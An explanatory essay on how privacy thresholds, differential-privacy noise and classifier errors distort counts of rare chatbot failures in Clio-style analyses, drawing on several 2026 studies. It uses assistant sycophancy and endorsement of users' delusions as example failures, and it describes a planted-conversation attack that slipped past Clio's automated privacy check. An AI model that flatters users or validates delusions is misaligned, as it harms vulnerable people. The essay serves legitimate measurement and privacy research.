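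Liu and colleagues also had a model rate how well the final cluster descriptions summarised the original conversations, from 1 (very poor) to 5 (excellent), and both systems averaged below 1.4. This does not contradict the 96% from Anthropic's manual review, in which reviewers judged summaries of single conversations. Clusters in the simplified Clio averaged about 150 conversations, and a description broad enough to cover that many will usually be a poor summary of any one of them. An analyst who sees only a cluster's description therefore knows very little about the individual conversations in it.

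### The 2026 pilot with outside researchers

For the 2026 pilot, Anthropic's researchers helped the Stanford, Oxford and METR groups word their facets so the tool could use them. The groups could revise the facets after trying them on WildChat. Anthropic then put the final versions through a legal and privacy review before running them on Claude conversations from April and May. Stanford and Oxford studied Claude.ai, and METR studied Claude Code.

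Anthropic could review the groups' drafts for privacy, misuse, confidential information and accuracy. It asked for some corrections to their descriptions of the tool, but had no say over the findings.

Anthropic's researchers normally revise their questions many times over several weeks. Anthropic says the outside groups couldn't do this because each new set of results would have needed another privacy review. The WildChat trial was therefore the outside groups' main chance to find a badly worded question.

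In *Human–AI Collaboration at Scale*, Shao, Zhao and colleagues at Stanford (2026) labelled ten WildChat conversations by hand for each facet and compared their labels with those of Claude Haiku 4.5, a much newer model than the ones Anthropic tested in 2024. The labels agreed only 56% of the time at first, so a better model doesn't make up for a loosely defined question. The researchers then sharpened their definitions until the model matched their labels on every conversation in the sample.

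The final 100% is weak evidence because it comes from the same conversations that were used to fix the questions. Even on ten new conversations, a classifier that is right 75% of the time would get a perfect score in about 6% of trials.

Shao and colleagues then ran the facets on 10,000 WildChat conversations to check that the answers did not all fall into one category. They used normalised entropy, which is 0 if every conversation gets the same answer and 1 if the answers are spread evenly. Four of their main facets scored between 0.75 and 0.80. This check can detect a facet that always gets the same answer, but it doesn't measure accuracy, since a model that answered at random would score 1. It is also unsuitable for rare failures, because a perfect yes-or-no classifier for a failure that occurs once in 10,000 conversations would score about 0.0015, nearly the same as a classifier that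 always answers no.

One of the group's main findings is that 49.7% of 249,834 Claude conversations contained some friction, caused by the user, the model or both. If every label were correct, the margin of error would be about 0.2 percentage points. Wrong labels are a larger source of uncertainty, and nobody has measured how often they occur on Claude's traffic.

METR could check some of Claude's answers against facts from outside the conversations. It asked Claude to estimate how long programming tasks would have taken without AI, and compared such estimates with completion times recorded in an earlier study of developers. Anthropic reports that the estimates and recorded times were correlated. The correlation supports using the estimates to rank tasks, but it doesn't show that they are accurate, because it would be just as high if Claude guessed twice the true time for every task.

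WildChat was a poor substitute for Claude's traffic. Some questions that had worked well on WildChat produced misleading categories when Anthropic ran them on Claude conversations. Anthropic attributes this to WildChat's larger share of casual and creative use. In 2024, Tamkin and colleagues had already found that a large share of WildChat consisted of requests to write prompts for Midjourney, an image generator. A few users can also account for much of a category. Among the conversations that models chose to leave, Ensign and colleagues found 728 about fish dying from farts, probably all from one person. *Adopt ≠ Adapt* (2026) reports huge spikes in daily conversations late in the extended WildChat collection, and leaves out everything from September 2024 onwards to avoid most of them.

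Anthropic removed one facet from the results it gave the Oxford group, which was studying how people feel while using Claude and how this relates to Claude's behaviour. Anthropic's staff had read the cluster descriptions before handing them over, and strongly suspected that a badly phrased prompt had made the descriptions for that facet misleading. They were reading only the descriptions, not the conversations, so they could catch the mistake only because the descriptions looked wrong. They would probably have passed a facet whose descriptions were just as inaccurate but sounded plausible.

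## What privacy thresholds and added noise remove from a count

A count can be wrong even when the model has labelled every conversation correctly. Clio withholds small groups to protect privacy, and rare failures form small groups, so the aggregation threshold hides many of the failures that safety researchers most want to count. An alternative, differential privacy, adds random noise to the results. The noise hardly affects a single count of a failure defined in advance, but it seriously degrades clustering.

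### How a rare failure disappears

Suppose Anthropic runs Clio on a sample with 40 conversations in which the assistant endorsed a delusion, and the aggregation threshold is 50 conversations (an invented figure). If k-means puts those 40 conversations in their own cluster, Clio may drop it, and the analyst then can't tell whether the sample contained 40 cases or none.

Clio may instead merge the cluster with others that are too small to release. It might combine the 40 conversations involving delusions with 35 about ghost sightings, and the analyst would see 75 conversations about unusual beliefs. The total still includes the 40, but the analyst can't separate them from the conversations about ghost sightings.

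Often the 40 conversations will not form their own cluster. If a typical cluster holds a hundred or more, they may well end up inside a larger one about disputes with neighbours. That cluster passes the threshold, and its name describes most of its members. Lowering the threshold would not help, because the threshold removed nothing.

K-means can also hide a failure that is well above the threshold by splitting it across several clusters. If the assistant endorsed a delusion in 196 conversations and k-means divided them evenly among four clusters, each would hold 49, and Clio could drop all four.

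Privacy checks can remove a cluster of failures because of its subject, even when the cluster is large. Tamkin and colleagues acknowledge that Clio's privacy layers may keep it from identifying some important clusters, including discussions of some public figures and organisations. If a model often repeated a false accusation against one politician, the final privacy check might remove the cluster no matter how many users had seen the accusation.

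### The lowest rate that passes a threshold

In the simplest case, k-means puts all the conversations with a given failure, and no others, in one cluster. If the failure's true prevalence per conversation is p, a sample of n conversations contains about n × p of them. The cluster reaches a threshold of T conversations only if p is about T/n or more. With a threshold of 50 and a sample of 250,000, the size of each study in Anthropic's 2026 pilot, the lowest visible rate is about one in 5,000. The failure in the first section that occurred once in 50,000 messages would be far below that rate.

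Near this limit, whether the cluster appears depends on chance. The number of cases in a random sample roughly follows a Poisson distribution, the standard model for counts of rare, independent events. If the expected number is 50, the actual number will usually be between 36 and 64. The table shows what an analyst would see over many runs of 250,000 conversations each, with a threshold of 50.

| True rate | Expected cases | Runs in which the cluster appears | Average size when it appears | Average size, counting absences as zero |
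|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 4,000 | 62.5 | 95% | 63 | 60 |
| 1 in 5,000 | 50 | 52% | 55 | 29 |
| 1 in 6,000 | 42 | 11% | 53 | 6 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 25 | almost none | 51 | 0 |

At a true rate of one in 5,000, the cluster appears in about 52% of runs. When it appears, it averages about 55 cases, because the analyst sees only the runs in which the count was high. The published rate would be about one in 4,500, about 10% too high. An analyst who treated every missing cluster as zero would get an average of about 29 cases, more than 40% too low.

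Trends are distorted even more than single counts. Suppose a company retrains its model and the failure becomes a third less common, falling from one in 4,000 to one in 6,000. The average published count would fall from 60 to 6, which would make it look as if the retraining had removed 90% of the problem.

Under these ideal conditions, a failure that occurred once in 4,000 conversations would produce a visible cluster in 95% of runs, so if no cluster appears, the rate is probably lower than that. But this inference doesn't hold if k-means splits the failure across several clusters. Ten clusters of 49 conversations each would all fall below the threshold, yet together they would contain 490 cases, or about one in every 510 conversations.

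A larger sample lowers the limit, because the threshold is a fixed number, not a percentage. With five million conversations, a failure that occurs once in 100,000 would meet a threshold of 50. Clio is cheap enough to run on that many, but the analyst would also have to raise the number of clusters in proportion. Otherwise the clusters would grow with the sample and absorb the extra cases.

### When a few accounts produce most of the cases

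Clio also requires each cluster to include a minimum number of distinct accounts. Suppose a failure occurs in 500 of the 250,000 conversations, but all 500 come from three accounts. Clio would drop the failure's cluster even though the failure is ten times as common as the conversation threshold requires.

How much this distorts the count depends on whether the researcher is counting conversations or users. The missing failure occurs in 0.2% of conversations, which is a large share, but it affects only a tiny share of users. A researcher who wants to know how many people encounter the failure has therefore lost almost nothing. The account minimum may even help that researcher, because it would have removed the 728 WildChat conversations about fish dying from farts, which probably all came from one person.

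People chatting normally are unlikely to produce such concentration. If a service had 100 million conversations during the study, a sample of 250,000 would contain one in every 400. The 500 sampled conversations would then represent about 200,000 conversations on the service, far more than three people could type, so the accounts would almost certainly be automated.

The account minimum matters more for small services and for studies that use a screener. If a screener keeps only conversations about delusional beliefs, a few people who talk to the chatbot all day could supply a large share of the remaining conversations. They may also be the users in the most danger. Anthropic's safety staff can still find these cases, because they run Clio without the thresholds, but nobody outside the company sees those results.

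### Working out what Clio suppressed

An analyst can sometimes recover a suppressed number by subtraction. In Anthropic's example, 70% of the conversations in a cluster of 100 show low frustration and 29% show medium. The one remaining conversation must show high frustration, even though Clio withheld that category. Anthropic does not treat this as a privacy violation unless it leads to a further disclosure, such as a sensitive fact about an identifiable person.

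The same subtraction works for failures if a categorical classifier sorted the conversations. Suppose its results show no delusional belief in 249,300 of 250,000 conversations, and show that the assistant declined to endorse one in another 660. If the only other category is "endorsed" and the threshold hides it, readers can still work out that it contains the remaining 40 conversations.

Subtraction needs exact counts, though. If the company rounds its percentages to whole numbers, as in Anthropic's example, each figure for a sample of 250,000 conversations could be off by up to 1,250. If Clio has suppressed two or more categories, subtraction gives only their combined total. Each of those categories must be smaller than the conversation threshold, unless Clio suppressed it for having too few accounts.

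For open-ended clusters, an analyst can use subtraction to find how many conversations are missing from the release, but not what they were about, so the result reveals very little about any one failure. Staff also remove some clusters by hand, often large ones. In the results for the Stanford group, staff edited or removed 1.9% of the clusters, which held 4.28% of the conversations, or about 10,700. A failure that occurs once in 5,000 conversations would be expected to appear in only 50 conversations in the whole dataset.

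### Why the minimums are rising

Anthropic's *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026) argues that researchers, policymakers and the public should have more data on how people use AI. Each data release also gives outsiders more text to search for clues about users. Anthropic therefore asked specialists at Imperial College London's AI Security and Privacy Lab to try to identify users from the pilot's clusters before publishing them.

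The specialists had two weeks, $1,000 in Claude credits with an offer of more, and a document listing the harms Anthropic wanted to prevent. These included linking a named person to a conversation, learning a sensitive fact about someone identifiable, and exposing a small group or an organisation's private plans. Anthropic reports that the specialists could not identify any user and found none of the listed harms. They did link one cluster to a popular open-source project with high confidence, because the cluster's description repeated distinctive wording from the project's text.

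Anthropic's definition doesn't count this as a privacy violation, since many unrelated people use the project. But a cluster description might expose a less widely used tool in the same way. Anthropic plans to raise the minimum number of users per cluster substantially, which it considers the most effective remedy. It also plans to change how Claude writes the descriptions and to run its own tests with the specialists' linking method before future releases.

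The higher minimum will make rare failures harder to see. Anthropic has not announced the new minimum, but if it rose from a hypothetical 50 to 500, the lowest visible rate in a sample of 250,000 conversations would go from one in 5,000 to one in 500. Anthropic would need 2.5 million conversations to get back to one in 5,000, and it has not announced any plan for larger samples.

Mehta (2026), in *CanaryBench*, measured how many clusters a minimum size removes. Mehta generated 3,000 artificial conversations on 24 topics, planted made-up email addresses and other unique strings in about 60% of them, and clustered them. When the published summary of each cluster quoted one of its conversations, planted strings leaked from 50 of the 52 clusters that contained any. Mehta then withheld clusters with fewer than 25 conversations and automatically deleted anything that looked like an identifier.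 The leaks stopped, but the number of published clusters fell 41%, from 54 to 32.

The planted strings also allow a rough estimate of how many conversations were in the missing clusters. The original clusters contained 1,835 planted strings, and the remaining ones contained 1,699. If the strings were spread evenly across conversations, the minimum removed only about 7% of the conversations, even though it removed 41% of the clusters. A company could truthfully report that its threshold left out little of its traffic, even if it left out nearly every unusual kind of conversation.

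*CanaryBench* is weaker evidence about how much privacy a minimum provides. Deletion alone might have stopped the leaks, because Mehta applied it together with the minimum and the deletion rules covered the planted strings. The high leak rate also does not apply to Clio, because Clio paraphrases conversations instead of quoting them.

### Planted conversations

A minimum cluster size protects a user only if the other conversations in the cluster are genuine. Annamalai and colleagues studied an attacker who adds fake conversations. Some of these end up in the same cluster as the target's conversation and influence the model's description of that cluster.

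The researchers tested the attack on a local copy of Clio, using 1,000 WildChat conversations plus 100 artificial medical ones as the targets. The attacker knew each imaginary patient's age, gender and one symptom, and wanted to learn the disease. A model that guessed from those facts alone was right 22% of the time. The attacker could decline to answer when the clusters revealed nothing useful. It answered for 65 of the 100 patients and got 64 right when Clio ran on Alibaba's Qwen models, and answered for 17 and got all of them right when Clio ran on Claude models.

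The attack was much less effective in larger samples. When the attacker knew five symptoms and Claude models ran Clio, the attack revealed the disease of 26% of patients in a sample of 1,000 conversations, 8% in 10,000 and 2% in 100,000. Larger samples therefore seem to protect privacy better, and they also make rarer failures visible. The researchers did not test a sample as large as the 250,000 conversations in Anthropic's pilot, and they point out that even 2% would be a serious breach for the people affected.

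Annamalai and colleagues ran Clio's final privacy check on 163 cluster descriptions from which the attacker had learned a disease. The check flagged none of them and gave more than half the best possible privacy rating. The model's explanation for its ratings was that ages, genders and common illnesses do not identify anyone. That is true of each fact alone, but a combination of them can sometimes identify a person.

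Anthropic considers attacks with planted conversations possible but impractical, because they would take far too much work for the information an attacker could gain. It announces the dates of a study only afterwards, so an outsider would not know when to plant conversations or what question the researchers were asking. The planted conversations would also have to be selected in random sampling, cluster tightly with the target's, and get past both automated and human review.

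Annamalai and colleagues reply that outside researchers now help design the studies, so those researchers or people they know could have the information that a stranger lacks. They add that Anthropic has reported malicious actors sending Claude huge numbers of conversations, and they criticise the Imperial College audit for not considering this kind of attacker. The criticism seems fair, because the specialists worked from finished clusters. Their audit is good evidence about what a reader of the published data can learn, but very little evidence about what someone who planted conversations could learn.

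Planted conversations could also distort a count without exposing anybody. Anthropic mentions that someone might use them to make a topic look larger than it is, or to make a cluster appear that would otherwise be too small to show. It classes this as a threat to research integrity and again relies on the attack being impractical. Counts of rare failures are the easiest to distort, because 50 extra cases would double a count of 50 but add only 0.1% to a count of 50,000.

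### Adding noise to a count

Differential privacy does not depend on guessing what an attacker knows. Let M be the whole procedure that turns conversations into published results, and let x and x′ be two datasets that differ by one record. M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every set E of possible results,

Pr[M(x) ∈ E] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(x′) ∈ E] + δ.

With ε = 1 and a very small δ, adding one person's record can make any result at most about 2.7 times as likely. A reader of the results therefore learns little about whether that record was in the data. A smaller ε gives more privacy and requires more noise.

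The noise added to a single count is small if each user can add at most one to that count. A common method adds a random whole number that is usually close to zero. With ε = 1, it is between −3 and 3 about 97% of the time. If 50 of 250,000 sampled conversations contain a failure, random sampling makes the estimate uncertain by about 14 cases either way, so the noise adds almost nothing to the uncertainty.

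When an analyst fixes the categories in advance, the system can publish a noisy count for every category, including empty ones. Open-ended categories need an extra rule, because a category's name might reveal that a particular person was in the data. For example, if only one user discussed a rare illness, listing that illness would expose the user.

The usual rule publishes a category only if its noisy count is at least

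1 + ln(1/(2δ))/ε.

A category with a true count of 1 can pass only if the noise is at least ln(1/(2δ))/ε. With the standard (Laplace) noise, this happens with probability exactly δ. For ε = 1 and δ equal to one in a million, the minimum noisy count is about 14. In a sample of 250,000, the lowest visible rate would be about one in 18,000, much lower than with the hypothetical threshold of 50.

This comparison makes differential privacy look better than it would in practice, because it assumes that each user contributes one conversation and that the analyst asks one question. If a user can contribute ten conversations, the noise must be large enough to hide all ten, and the minimum becomes roughly ten times as high. Extra questions also weaken the privacy guarantee. By the simplest accounting, the values of ε for separate questions add up, so a study with 20 facets and a total ε of 1 could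 use only 0.05 for each. The minimum for an open-ended category would then be more than 260. Even for a fixed category, the published count would often be wrong by dozens, so it would be nearly useless if the true count were 40.

### What Urania loses

Liu and colleagues designed *Urania* to apply differential privacy throughout the clustering and description of conversations. Urania summarises and embeds each conversation as Clio does. A private version of k-means then picks the cluster centres, adding enough noise that no single conversation affects them much. Urania also adds noise to each cluster's size and skips clusters whose noisy size is too small.

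A model then reads the summaries of a sample of conversations from each remaining cluster and chooses up to five keywords for each conversation from a fixed list of about 200. Urania adds noise to the keyword counts and keeps the most frequent keywords. A model writes the cluster's description from those keywords alone, so the description can't leak anything that the keywords don't contain.

The researchers compared the results with those of their simplified Clio, which adds no noise and is not limited to keywords. They measured what share of the simplified Clio's topics also appeared in Urania's descriptions. In the table, the total ε is the sum of the amounts used for clustering, cluster sizes, keyword counts and building the keyword list.

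| Urania setting | Total ε | Share of topics kept |
|---|---|---|
| Keywords, no noise | no limit | 91% |
| Very low privacy | 17 | 72% |
| Low privacy | 14 | 46% |
| Medium privacy | 8 | 27% |
| High privacy | 5 | 8% |

The first row separates the effect of the keywords from that of the noise. Writing descriptions from keywords loses at most about 9% of the topics, and some of that loss may be ordinary variation between two runs. Noise causes the rest of the loss, up to 83 percentage points at the strictest setting. Even at that setting, one conversation could make some results about 150 times as likely. The loosest setting gives almost no protection, because it allows a factor of about 24 million.

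Liu and colleagues attribute most of this damage to the private k-means algorithm. As the noise increases, the algorithm finds fewer usable cluster centres and puts many of them far from any real conversations. The number of clusters falls from about 3,700 at the loosest privacy setting to about 300 at the strictest. Between the two loosest settings, the cluster count falls by only 11%, but the share of topics kept falls by 36%. The researchers suspect that the algorithm systematically excludes certain kinds of conversation, but could not tell which. Rare kinds seem the most likely to be excluded, since the algorithm is less likely to place a centre near a small group of conversations.

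The share of topics kept doesn't measure how much detail the descriptions have lost, and the keywords do more harm to that detail. In one example, a user asked whether the assistant spoke Russian. The simplified Clio put the conversation under Russian language support, and Urania put it under "AI-Powered Applications and Open Source Technology". The researchers explain that a word like "Russian" may not be on the keyword list, and descriptions are then unlikely to mention it.

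A rare failure would have the same problem. When Urania builds its keyword list from the conversations themselves, it applies a release rule much like the one above. With ε = 1 and δ at one in a million, the minimum is again 14 if each conversation has one keyword, but it rises to 66 if each has five. In the five-keyword case, a word such as "delusion" would have to be a keyword for about 66 conversations to have an even chance of passing. It could still be dropped afterward, when a model cuts several thousand candidates down to the 200 most representative. An analyst who had already decided to look for delusions could add the word by hand.

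A better keyword list recovers some of the loss. At the low-privacy setting, the share of topics kept ranged from 45% to 59% depending on how the researchers built the list. Despite the loss, a model that judged the descriptions chose Urania's over the simplified Clio's in 62% to 70% of comparisons. Liu and colleagues suspect that the model favored broad descriptions and that people would notice the missing detail. Broad descriptions are worse for counting failures.

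Noise can also add things to the descriptions that were never in the conversations. Annamalai and colleagues tried their attack on a version of Urania whose keywords were a list of diseases. With a total ε of 25, only 15% to 51% of the attacker's answers were correct, depending on the models, compared with 100% against Clio in the same test. The noise sometimes added a disease that nobody in the cluster had mentioned, so neither the attacker nor an honest analyst counting conversations about diseases could trust the descriptions. With ε at 50, the attacker's accuracy rose to between 58% and 100%.

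Urania's privacy guarantee applies to each conversation, not each user. If someone has 20 conversations in the sample, the effective ε for that person could be up to 20 times as high, or 100 at the strictest setting, which is no real protection. Liu and colleagues leave protecting whole users to future work.

### Noisy totals for concepts fixed in advance

In *Differentially Private Semantic Plans for Aggregate Insight Generation*, Razeghi (2026) avoids private clustering by fixing the list of concepts to count before looking at the protected data. The system, DP-SPIN, matches each text to at most three of these concepts and divides a total weight of 1 among the matches. It then adds up the weights for each concept, adds noise to the totals and publishes the ten largest. A model writes a report from these ten totals, and a separate program rejects any draft that mentions an unpublished concept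 or gets a ranking wrong.

DP-SPIN can protect whole users. It adds up everything one person contributed and scales the sum down if it exceeds a fixed limit, so even a person with 500 conversations can't change the totals by more than that limit. Heavy users therefore count for less than their share of conversations, much as they do under an account minimum.

Razeghi tested the system on consumer complaints, beauty product reviews and restaurant reviews, but not on chatbot conversations. When DP-SPIN added noise to every total before choosing the ten largest, the published concepts had most of the weight of the true top ten. This method sometimes chose the wrong concept for one of the last places, where several totals were close together. Choosing the concepts privately before adding noise only to their totals worked less well at small values of ε.

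Razeghi built a system modelled on Urania to compare with DP-SPIN, and had a model score both systems' reports from 1 to 5 at ε = 1. DP-SPIN's reports scored 4.67 to 5.00 for faithfulness to the published data, and the Urania-style reports scored 3.67 to 4.00. The Urania-style reports scored the same or slightly higher for insight. Each score is an average over only three reports. The model compared each report with the noisy data published by the system that wrote it, so the scores don't measure how much either system lost from the original texts.

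DP-SPIN would rarely report a rare failure. Razeghi added an artificial concept to the list, planted texts that matched it, and found that the system seldom published the concept when only a few texts matched. In the version that adds noise to every total, rare concepts go unreported mainly because the system publishes only ten concepts. The noise already protects every total, so the system could publish them all with the same privacy guarantee, including the total for a failure that red-teamers had found.

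Even then, the total would not be a prevalence. If a user asks for help with a spreadsheet, complains about work and then gets the assistant to endorse a delusion, DP-SPIN might give the delusion only a third of the conversation's weight, so three such conversations would count as one. To count failures, a company would do better to have a categorical classifier label each conversation as containing a failure or not, and add the noise to the number that do.

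## How errors of summary and classification change a count

The noise that protects users' privacy barely changes a classifier's count, but the classifier's own mistakes can change it a great deal. Call the true prevalence of a failure p, the classifier's sensitivity Se and its specificity Sp. The classifier flags a share Se of the conversations that contain the failure, and a share 1 − Sp of those that don't. The rate it reports, q, is therefore

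q = p × Se + (1 − p) × (1 − Sp).

If a failure occurs in one conversation in 10,000, a million conversations contain 100 cases. The table shows what a classifier with 90% sensitivity would report for them.

| Specificity | Real cases flagged | False flags | Reported rate | Reported rate ÷ true rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 90 | 9,999 | 1.01% | 101 |
| 99.9% | 90 | 1,000 | 0.109% | 11 |
| 99.99% | 90 | 100 | 0.019% | 1.9 |
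| 99.999% | 90 | 10 | 0.010% | 1.0 |

The last row is correct only because ten false flags happen to replace the ten missed cases.

When failures are rare, false positives are the main concern. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) describes how Pinterest uses a model to make a daily estimate of the share of views that go to posts that break its rules. Because most of these violations are rare, Pinterest writes the model's instructions mainly to avoid false positives.

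The same mistakes hardly change the count when a problem is common. *Agent Skills in the Wild* (2026), a study of security holes in add-ons for AI agents, used a classifier with a sensitivity of 82.5% and a specificity of 94.2%. The study reports that the classifier flagged 26.1% of the add-ons, and that correcting for its errors gives 26.5%. If the same classifier were looking for a problem that never occurred, it would still flag 5.8% of them.

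Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, show that for a classifier with sensitivity Se and specificity Sp, the reported rate is too high when the true rate is below (1 − Sp)/(2 − Se − Sp) and too low when it is above. With a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 99.9%, that threshold is about 1%, so the classifier would overstate the rate of any failure that occurs in fewer than about one conversation in 100.

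### Correcting the reported rate

Anyone who knows the sensitivity and specificity can solve the equation for the true rate:

p = (q + Sp − 1)/(Se + Sp − 1).

This is the Rogan–Gladen estimator, published in 1978 for medical screening tests. The numerator subtracts the false flags, and the denominator mostly corrects for missed cases. For the table's second row, it gives (0.00109 − 0.001)/0.899, or about one in 10,000, which is correct.

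Because 0.00109 and 0.001 are nearly equal, a tiny error in the specificity makes the corrected rate badly wrong. If the company believed the specificity was 99.91% when it was 99.90%, the corrected rate would be 2.1 in 10,000, about twice the true rate. If it believed the specificity was 99.89%, the corrected rate would be negative.

Edwards, Zivich and colleagues (2026), in *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification*, apply the correction to a survey in East Africa in which 12 of 225 pregnant participants (5.3%) tested positive for HIV. It lowers the estimate to 2.4%, but the standard error is 3.7 percentage points, so the data are compatible with anything from zero to nearly 10%. About four fifths of the variance comes from uncertainty about the test's specificity, which another study had measured on only 32 people without HIV.

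Some researchers replace impossible results with zero. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) does this whenever a classifier's reported rate falls below 3.2%, its estimated false positive rate. Such a zero means only that false positives could account for every case the classifier flagged.

The correction also fails when a classifier flags nothing. *Catching One in Five* (2026) examines a model that checked the work of AI agents handling transactions and caught only about a fifth of the known kinds of failure. It flagged no failures in one batch that contained some, and no formula can recover the true number from a count of zero. Where the model did flag failures, the correction was only a rough guide, because the researchers had measured sensitivity per kind of failure, while the reported rate was per turn of conversation.

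Companies will often want to know whether a failure became more common after they released a new model. Measuring the classifier's error rates once and reusing them for both models can reverse the result. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) shows this in a test on biology questions, where the same judge was much better at marking one model's answers than another's. Using one set of error rates for both made the better model look worse, with a confidence interval that excluded the true value.

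Fiedler recommends checking Se + Sp − 1, known as Youden's J, for each model before trusting a comparison. It is 1 for a perfect classifier and 0 for a useless one. This is good advice for common outcomes, but the corrected rate of a rare failure can be badly wrong even when J is high. For example, if a new chatbot's warmer tone causes slightly more false positives, specificity might fall from 99.9% to 99.8%, and J only from 0.899 to 0.898. But if the company still uses the old specificity, its corrected rate will jump from one in 10,000 to 12 in 10,000, even though the new chatbot fails exactly as often as the old one.

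### Failures that summaries leave out

So far the classifier has read each conversation in full, but Clio's open-ended clusters depend on short summaries, so they miss any failure that a summary omits. If an assistant endorses a delusion in one reply of a long conversation about work, the summary will probably describe the work. Tamkin and colleagues also warn that the summarising model can misread slang and miss sarcasm or recent news.

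Putting each conversation in a single cluster loses more cases. Anthropic estimates that roughly 10% of conversations span several topics, but that is an average, and the share may be much higher among the conversations being counted. In Anthropic's 2025 study of emotional conversations, Claude could put a conversation in more than one category, and the *Appendix to “How People Use Claude for Support, Advice, and Companionship”* (2025) reports that in every category except sexual roleplay, most conversations also counted as personal advice. If 60% of the conversations in which an assistant endorsed a delusion also covered something else, and Clio filed half of those under the other topic, the relevant clusters would miss 30% of the cases even if every summary were accurate.

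The privacy instructions can remove the detail that makes an answer a failure. Clio's prompt forbids proper nouns in summaries. If a chatbot gives voters in one US state the wrong registration deadline, a summary that follows the prompt leaves out the state, and the conversation looks the same as one in which the chatbot gave the right deadline. The same would happen if a chatbot recommended a dangerous dose of a particular brand of medicine or repeated a false story about a particular person.

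A categorical classifier avoids most of these losses. It can take the whole transcript as input and return yes or no, with separate questions for the spreadsheet and the delusion. Its output contains no names, so Tamkin and colleagues left the ban on names out of the prompt for such facets.

Even a classifier can't detect some failures. Anthropic's 2025 study ignored files and attachments, so the classifier could not have detected that Claude had misread a user's attached medical report. A classifier may also make the same mistakes as the chatbot. If Claude has learned the wrong registration deadline, a classifier that uses Claude will probably mark an answer with that deadline as correct.

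### Problems that questions and prompts add

Other errors make failures look more common than they are. In August 2026, Anthropic described several of them in guidance for people using data from its pilot with outside researchers.

The first comes from asking a question that assumes a problem. If a facet requires Claude to criticise the assistant's behaviour in every conversation, Claude will find something to criticise, however small. Anthropic gives the example of a facet about users' attitudes to running. If someone asked for book recommendations, Claude might conclude that they dislike running because they seem to prefer sitting down.

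False positives can greatly inflate a count of failures. Suppose a facet records what the assistant did wrong, and Claude answers "flattery" for 1% of the conversations where the assistant did nothing wrong. A million such conversations would add 10,000 false cases to the count. Anthropic strongly recommends against drawing conclusions about harms from facets of this kind.

Clio's prompts also favour harmful descriptions. The prompt for proposing broad category names includes the line "clusters that clearly describe harmful behavior are slightly preferred". This helps safety staff notice abuse, but it can also affect counts, because Claude proposes the categories before it sorts clusters into them. If one category is about validating paranoia, Claude may put a borderline cluster about difficult neighbours there, and every conversation in that cluster will add to the category's total.

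Anthropic says that Claude tends to describe minor behaviour in strong terms. It may label ordinary legal guidance "uncredentialed legal advice" and a correct answer without caveats "overconfidence". The name of a cluster also tends to reflect its most concerning members. A cluster of 500 conversations called "uncritical sycophancy" might contain 50 in which the assistant endorsed something dangerous and 450 in which it agreed with a user who was right.

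These biases are another reason to follow Anthropic's advice to measure prevalence with categorical classifiers rather than clusters. Clio's published accuracy does not show that these biases are small, because Anthropic measured that accuracy only on topics.

These upward errors don't reliably cancel out the omissions. In a million conversations with 100 real cases, omissions can lower the count by at most 100, while a badly worded question can add thousands. But a well-worded question about a failure that the model rarely detects will give a count that is too low. Without human labels, an analyst usually can't tell whether a count is too high or too low.

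### Why two runs disagree, and what error bars leave out

Clio's clusters differ between runs in part because language models choose their words with some randomness. A setting called temperature controls the amount. At zero, a model nearly always picks the most likely next word, and higher values allow more variety. In 2024, Tamkin and colleagues used a temperature of 0.2 for summaries and 1 for cluster names.

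Anthropic explains in its 2025 appendix why it chose a temperature of 0.2. Zero is usually best for classification, but if the model produces an unusable answer at zero, asking again will probably produce the same one. A temperature of 0.2 adds a little randomness, so a second attempt may work.

Small changes in the wording of summaries can have larger effects on the clusters. A model might summarise a conversation as "seeking reassurance about being watched" in one run and "discussing a dispute with neighbours" in the next. K-means may then put the conversation in a different cluster, and if enough conversations move, the clusters' centres move too. A cluster could therefore grow from 300 conversations to 400 between two runs even if users and the chatbot behaved the same way.

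An analyst can measure this variation by running the same data through the system several times. For a categorical classifier, the analyst only needs to count how many labels change. But repeated runs do not reveal errors that happen every time. If a question leads Claude to mistake comfort for endorsement, it will probably do so on every run, so averaging the runs will not remove the error.

The standard confidence interval for a percentage accounts only for chance in which conversations were sampled. With a sample of 250,000 and the classifier from the table's second row, the reported rate would be about 0.109%, with a 95% interval from 0.096% to 0.122%. The true rate is 0.01%, far below that interval. A sample 100 times as large would narrow the interval to between 0.108% and 0.110%, still far above the true rate. In simulations by Lee and colleagues, intervals of this kind almost never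 contained the true rate.

Published figures from Clio have this limitation. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) studied 1.5 million Claude.ai conversations and found signs in 0.048% of them that the user had actually come to hold distorted beliefs. The 95% interval, 0.045% to 0.052%, covers only sampling error. If the system wrongly flagged one conversation in 2,000, false flags could account for the whole figure. The screener kept almost 90% of the relevant conversations in a validation test, so it also lost some real cases. If the next classifier caught 90% of the relevant conversations that were kept, the two steps together would catch about 81%.

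A better interval includes the uncertainty about the classifier's accuracy. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* repeats the whole calculation 10,000 times, each time with a new sample of the data and new values for sensitivity and specificity that are consistent with the hand-labelled examples. The middle 95% of the results form the interval. Its quality is limited by the hand-labelled examples, of which there were 164.

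### What hand labels can repair

Some fixes need no human labels. Anthropic recommends including an option such as "nothing notable" or "n/a" in every facet, so that Claude can choose it instead of inventing a problem. Alternatively, a separate classifier can first pick out the conversations that contain a problem, and Clio can then cluster only those.

Researchers can also check two classifiers against each other. In 2025, Anthropic had Claude judge whether conversations were emotionally significant, separately from sorting them into categories such as coaching and companionship. The categories missed 14% of the emotionally significant conversations. Anthropic's researchers then used Clio to cluster all the conversations, and examined those on which the two methods disagreed most. These were often about medical information, dreams or poetry, which the researchers had meant to exclude. This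 helps find gaps without reading anyone's messages, but it won't reveal a failure that both classifiers miss.

Measuring a classifier's error rates requires conversations whose correct labels are known. One approach is to have people label a random sample and use it to estimate sensitivity and specificity. This is very inefficient for a rare failure. With a true rate of one in 10,000 and a specificity of 99.9%, people would have to label about 1.9 million conversations to estimate the corrected rate to within 50%. If they ignored the classifier and counted the failures themselves, they would need only about 150,000.

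Lee and colleagues found the same problem in a much easier setting. They had seven models judge which of two chatbot answers people would prefer. For a fixed number of human labels, none of the models was accurate enough for its corrected estimate to beat an estimate from the human labels alone.

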